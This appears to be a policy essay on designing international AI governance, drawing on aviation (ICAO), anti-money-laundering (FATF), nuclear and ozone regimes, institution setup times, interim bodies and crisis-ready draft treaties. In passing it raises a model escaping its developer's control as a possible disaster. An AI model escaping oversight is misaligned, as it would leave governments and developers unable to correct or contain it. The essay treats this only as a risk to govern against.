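ICAO cannot punish anyone, so other states decide what to do about a bad regulator. In May 2021 the American aviation authority found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The restrictions ended in September 2023, after American experts helped the Mexican regulator fix the problems.

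Smaller markets can also act against a powerful country's product. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. Their regulators had relied on the American certificate. For AI, countries could likewise accept one another's tests in normal times and keep the right to suspend a model.

Aviation also has a better way of learning from mistakes than AI does. Investigators look for the cause of an accident without assigning blame, and pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear that a court will use the report against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, and might have done so sooner with such protection. But a developer can keep quiet about a break-in that nobody else has noticed,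 while an aircraft crash is usually noticed, so AI developers would also need a duty to report.

Angulo Troconis and Melamed want an "ICAO for AI" that would set safety rules and leave export controls and access to compute to smaller groups of countries. This would probably make agreement easier, but the regime would lose most of what it could offer in return for safety commitments. It would also lose the ability to restrict chip supplies, which Belfield would use as a penalty.

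Some of aviation's advantages do not apply to AI. An airline that neglects safety may lose its own aircraft and customers, while much of the risk an AI developer creates can fall on people who have no dealings with it. A foreign aircraft also needs a country's permission to land there, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet before their government knows it exists.

ICAO has little power over a determined state. Its founding convention does not cover military aircraft, and its procedures can take years. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention in the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine almost 11 years earlier. ICAO's legal director says that such disputes increasingly distract its governing bodies from their work on standards (CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026)).

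Even routine cooperation needs constant attention. In October 2026, 79 years after it was founded, ICAO called countries' enforcement of the basic rules of flying "inconsistent", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026). ICAO's legal committee proposed a new platform to help governments find and contact the responsible officials in other countries.

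### Money laundering: peer review and a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989, and in April 1990 it published 40 recommendations against money laundering. Officials from member countries examine one another's laws and how well those laws work. FATF then lists the countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere check payments to and from those countries more carefully or refuse them.

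Morse uses FATF as an example of enforcement by outsiders. FATF has no legal status, yet its recommendations have spread to about 200 economies. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on FATF's grey list, the milder of its two lists, reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

An AI version could send staff from several safety institutes to examine how another country tests models and handles incidents. If the country did badly, it could be listed, and cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers could then, like banks, take more care in dealing with it. They would do so only if their governments penalised careless dealings with listed countries, as bank regulators do. The system could start sooner than an inspectorate because the reviewers would examine public authorities and would not need access to model weights.

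Listing works best against countries that depend on foreign banks, and much less well against the strongest members. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for failing to find out who really owns companies registered there, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to close the gap in January 2021, and companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. Peer review influenced US policy, but slowly, and the next administration could undo the result.

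North Korea has been on FATF's blacklist for years and has kept stealing cryptocurrency to help pay for its weapons. An AI blacklist could similarly raise costs for a government that refused to cooperate, but it would not reveal what that government was training in a military data centre.

### Many institutions instead of one

Some researchers doubt that any one organisation could do all this work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority. Climate policy works this way, with UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller groups of large economies. For AI, different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share benefits and deal with security threats.

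This arrangement lets governments choose different partners for different problems. Every country could join a scientific panel, while a small group with the necessary expertise worked on testing. Governments could also begin with voluntary commitments where a treaty would take too long. But nobody would be responsible for filling gaps, and a government that disliked one body could join or create another. Carnegie warned of this in March 2024, before China founded its own AI organisation and the United States launched Pax Silica.

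In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) consider attempts to centralise AI governance premature and want to expand the present network. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If several groups try different approaches, some will do better than expected, and a failure in one place need not stop the others.

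Their best evidence is how quickly the G7 agreed on its Hiroshima code of conduct. Work began in May 2023 and finished that October, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting the code. But the code is voluntary, and after Chernobyl governments agreed on a binding convention just as fast.

The comparison with the internet is less convincing on enforcement. A network that doesn't use the shared protocols cannot exchange data with the others, so its owner has a strong reason to follow them. AI developers lack that incentive, because a model works just as well if it doesn't meet a safety standard. Kerry and colleagues also concede that the internet helped spread harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

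Duplication helps find problems, since one institute may notice a danger that another has missed. It does not help much with access, because a developer that can legally refuse one institute can refuse the others too. Kerry and colleagues accept that a broad agreement on military AI requires the United States and China to agree first, so their network depends on the same two governments as an agency would.

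None of these designs could stop a state determined to train a dangerous model in secret. The IAEA could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons either, but its inspectors discovered that the country's plutonium declaration was false. An auditor who examined only laws and regulators would probably have missed this.

### How long does it take?

The postwar institutions took two and a half to five and a half years to go from a first plan to a working body, while the UN's AI Panel took less time.

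| Institution | First plan | Founding text | Start of work | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Keynes's first draft, September 1941 | July 1944 | March 1947 | 5 years 6 months |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| ICAO | American invitation to the Chicago conference, September 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 7 months |
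| UN AI Panel | Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | August 2025 | Appointment of members, February 2026 | 1 year 5 months |

These totals depend on which plan is counted as the first. Counting from the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946, the IAEA took more than 11 years to set up. ICAO looks fast partly because governments had been cooperating on aviation rules since the 1919 Paris convention. Opening an office is also easier than starting inspections, and the IAEA did not approve its first safeguards system until 1961.

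The Panel was quick to set up because it only assesses evidence, and states had little to fear from it. It may still be too slow for its own purpose. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Panel warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

Governments can act faster than they did in the 1940s. The IPS Journal article, by a former OECD chief of staff, mentions the Financial Action Task Force and the International Energy Agency. Rich oil-importing countries founded the energy agency in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. Both bodies began as small groups of countries that broadly agreed on the problem, and neither required the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories.

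For AI, even a few years could be a long time. The IMF opened for business 32 months after the Bretton Woods conference. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them, doubles every four months. The same 32 months would then contain

32 ÷ 4 = 8 doublings, and 2⁸ = 256.

If a system could complete one-hour tasks when the delegates signed, its successor would be able to complete 256-hour tasks, or more than six weeks of full-time work, by the time the institution opened.

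This is not a forecast, since the trend could change or stop. With a doubling time of seven months, the tasks AI systems can complete would become about 24 times as long, and with a doubling time of a year, about six times. Danger also does not grow in step with task length, because a system that can work for longer on a test may still be unable to make a weapon or escape its developer's control. But even at the slower rate, inspectors would start work on a later generation of models than the one the rules were written for. The IMF did not have this problem, since an exchange rate in 1947 was much the same thing as in 1944. This is another reason for an AI treaty to let a technical committee revise its tests and thresholds.

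### Starting before the treaty is ready

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that charitable foundations pay for a provisional body now, since a permanent one could take years or decades. The provisional body would bring together experts, help governments avoid incompatible rules and publish its findings. It could usefully write test methods and train future inspectors, but it could not require companies to do anything.

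Money might also be short. Harris and Deb estimate that private American foundations gave AI programmes more than $300 million between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Britain alone committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI safety institute.

Governments could create a stronger interim body themselves, as they did for aviation. Delegates at the Chicago conference signed an interim agreement alongside the main convention, and a provisional organisation started work in mid-1945, almost two years before enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force. A few willing governments could do the same for AI by lending staff and giving them access to incident reports. The interim body could then pass its methods and trained staff to the permanent one.

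The national safety institutes could supply many of those people. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the institutes a formal role in emergencies, with triggers defined in advance. They draw on the WannaCry attack of May 2017, when malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old, but other organisations accepted its lead because it had the technical knowledge.

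That authority ended at the British border. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. Safety institutes have the same weakness because each answers to its own government. An American institute could hardly lead an investigation in China. The institutes could still agree now on whom to call at any hour and what information to share, which would require very little.

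A framework convention is another way to start early. States first sign a general treaty that sets aims and regular meetings, and add binding protocols later. [Re]Group reports that Singapore proposed one for AI at the UN in September 2026. The ozone treaties are the best precedent. A 1985 convention contained few firm duties, but the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. Its members can tighten those limits by a special majority vote that binds all of them without further ratification, a procedure that would also suit compute thresholds.

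A framework convention on AI could give leaders something to sign quickly but leave the difficult part undone. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions targets came into force only in 2005, without the United States. The ozone negotiators had an easier task because relatively few companies made the chemicals and industry could develop substitutes. Few companies make advanced chips, too, but a government that wants the most capable AI has no substitute for it.

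The size of a meeting also affects how quickly it can reach agreement. Before the Delhi summit in February 2026, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the event would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. A small drafting group that reported to a wider meeting, like the subcommittees in Chicago, would have a better chance of producing one.

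### Waiting for a crisis, with a draft ready

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding rules for frontier AI may become possible only after a disaster, so they want governments to have draft agreements ready. Negotiators could settle the purpose, language and procedures in calm conditions, and draft separate sections that they could later adapt to a financial failure, a weapons accident or an escaped model.

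Their example is the Kigali Amendment, an agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016. This is good evidence that early drafting helps, but it shows little about crises because no sudden disaster prompted the agreement. Chernobyl fits their argument better. In January 1985 the IAEA had published guidelines on warning other countries about nuclear accidents, and negotiators could build on them when they wrote the notification convention after the accident in 1986.

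A crisis does not always lead to cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the 2008 financial crisis led to cooperation because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not make them cooperate, and countries adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began.

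The AI break-ins of 2026 met only some of these conditions. Investigators established fairly well what had happened, and some institutes had relevant expertise. But the break-ins harmed only a few organisations, no major power suffered badly, and no international body was in charge of the response. Governments mostly issued voluntary declarations and planned further talks. A larger disaster might produce a stronger response, or it might lead the United States and China to blame each other.

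Relying on a crisis is also dangerous. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, many people could die before diplomats met, and some failures might leave no chance to repair the rules afterwards. Governments in a hurry may also favour their own interests. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules written after the 2008 crisis, although it had hit them too. If Kenya, India and Brazil help draft rules for AI beforehand, they will at least have a text to defend when the largest powers want to settle the matter quickly.
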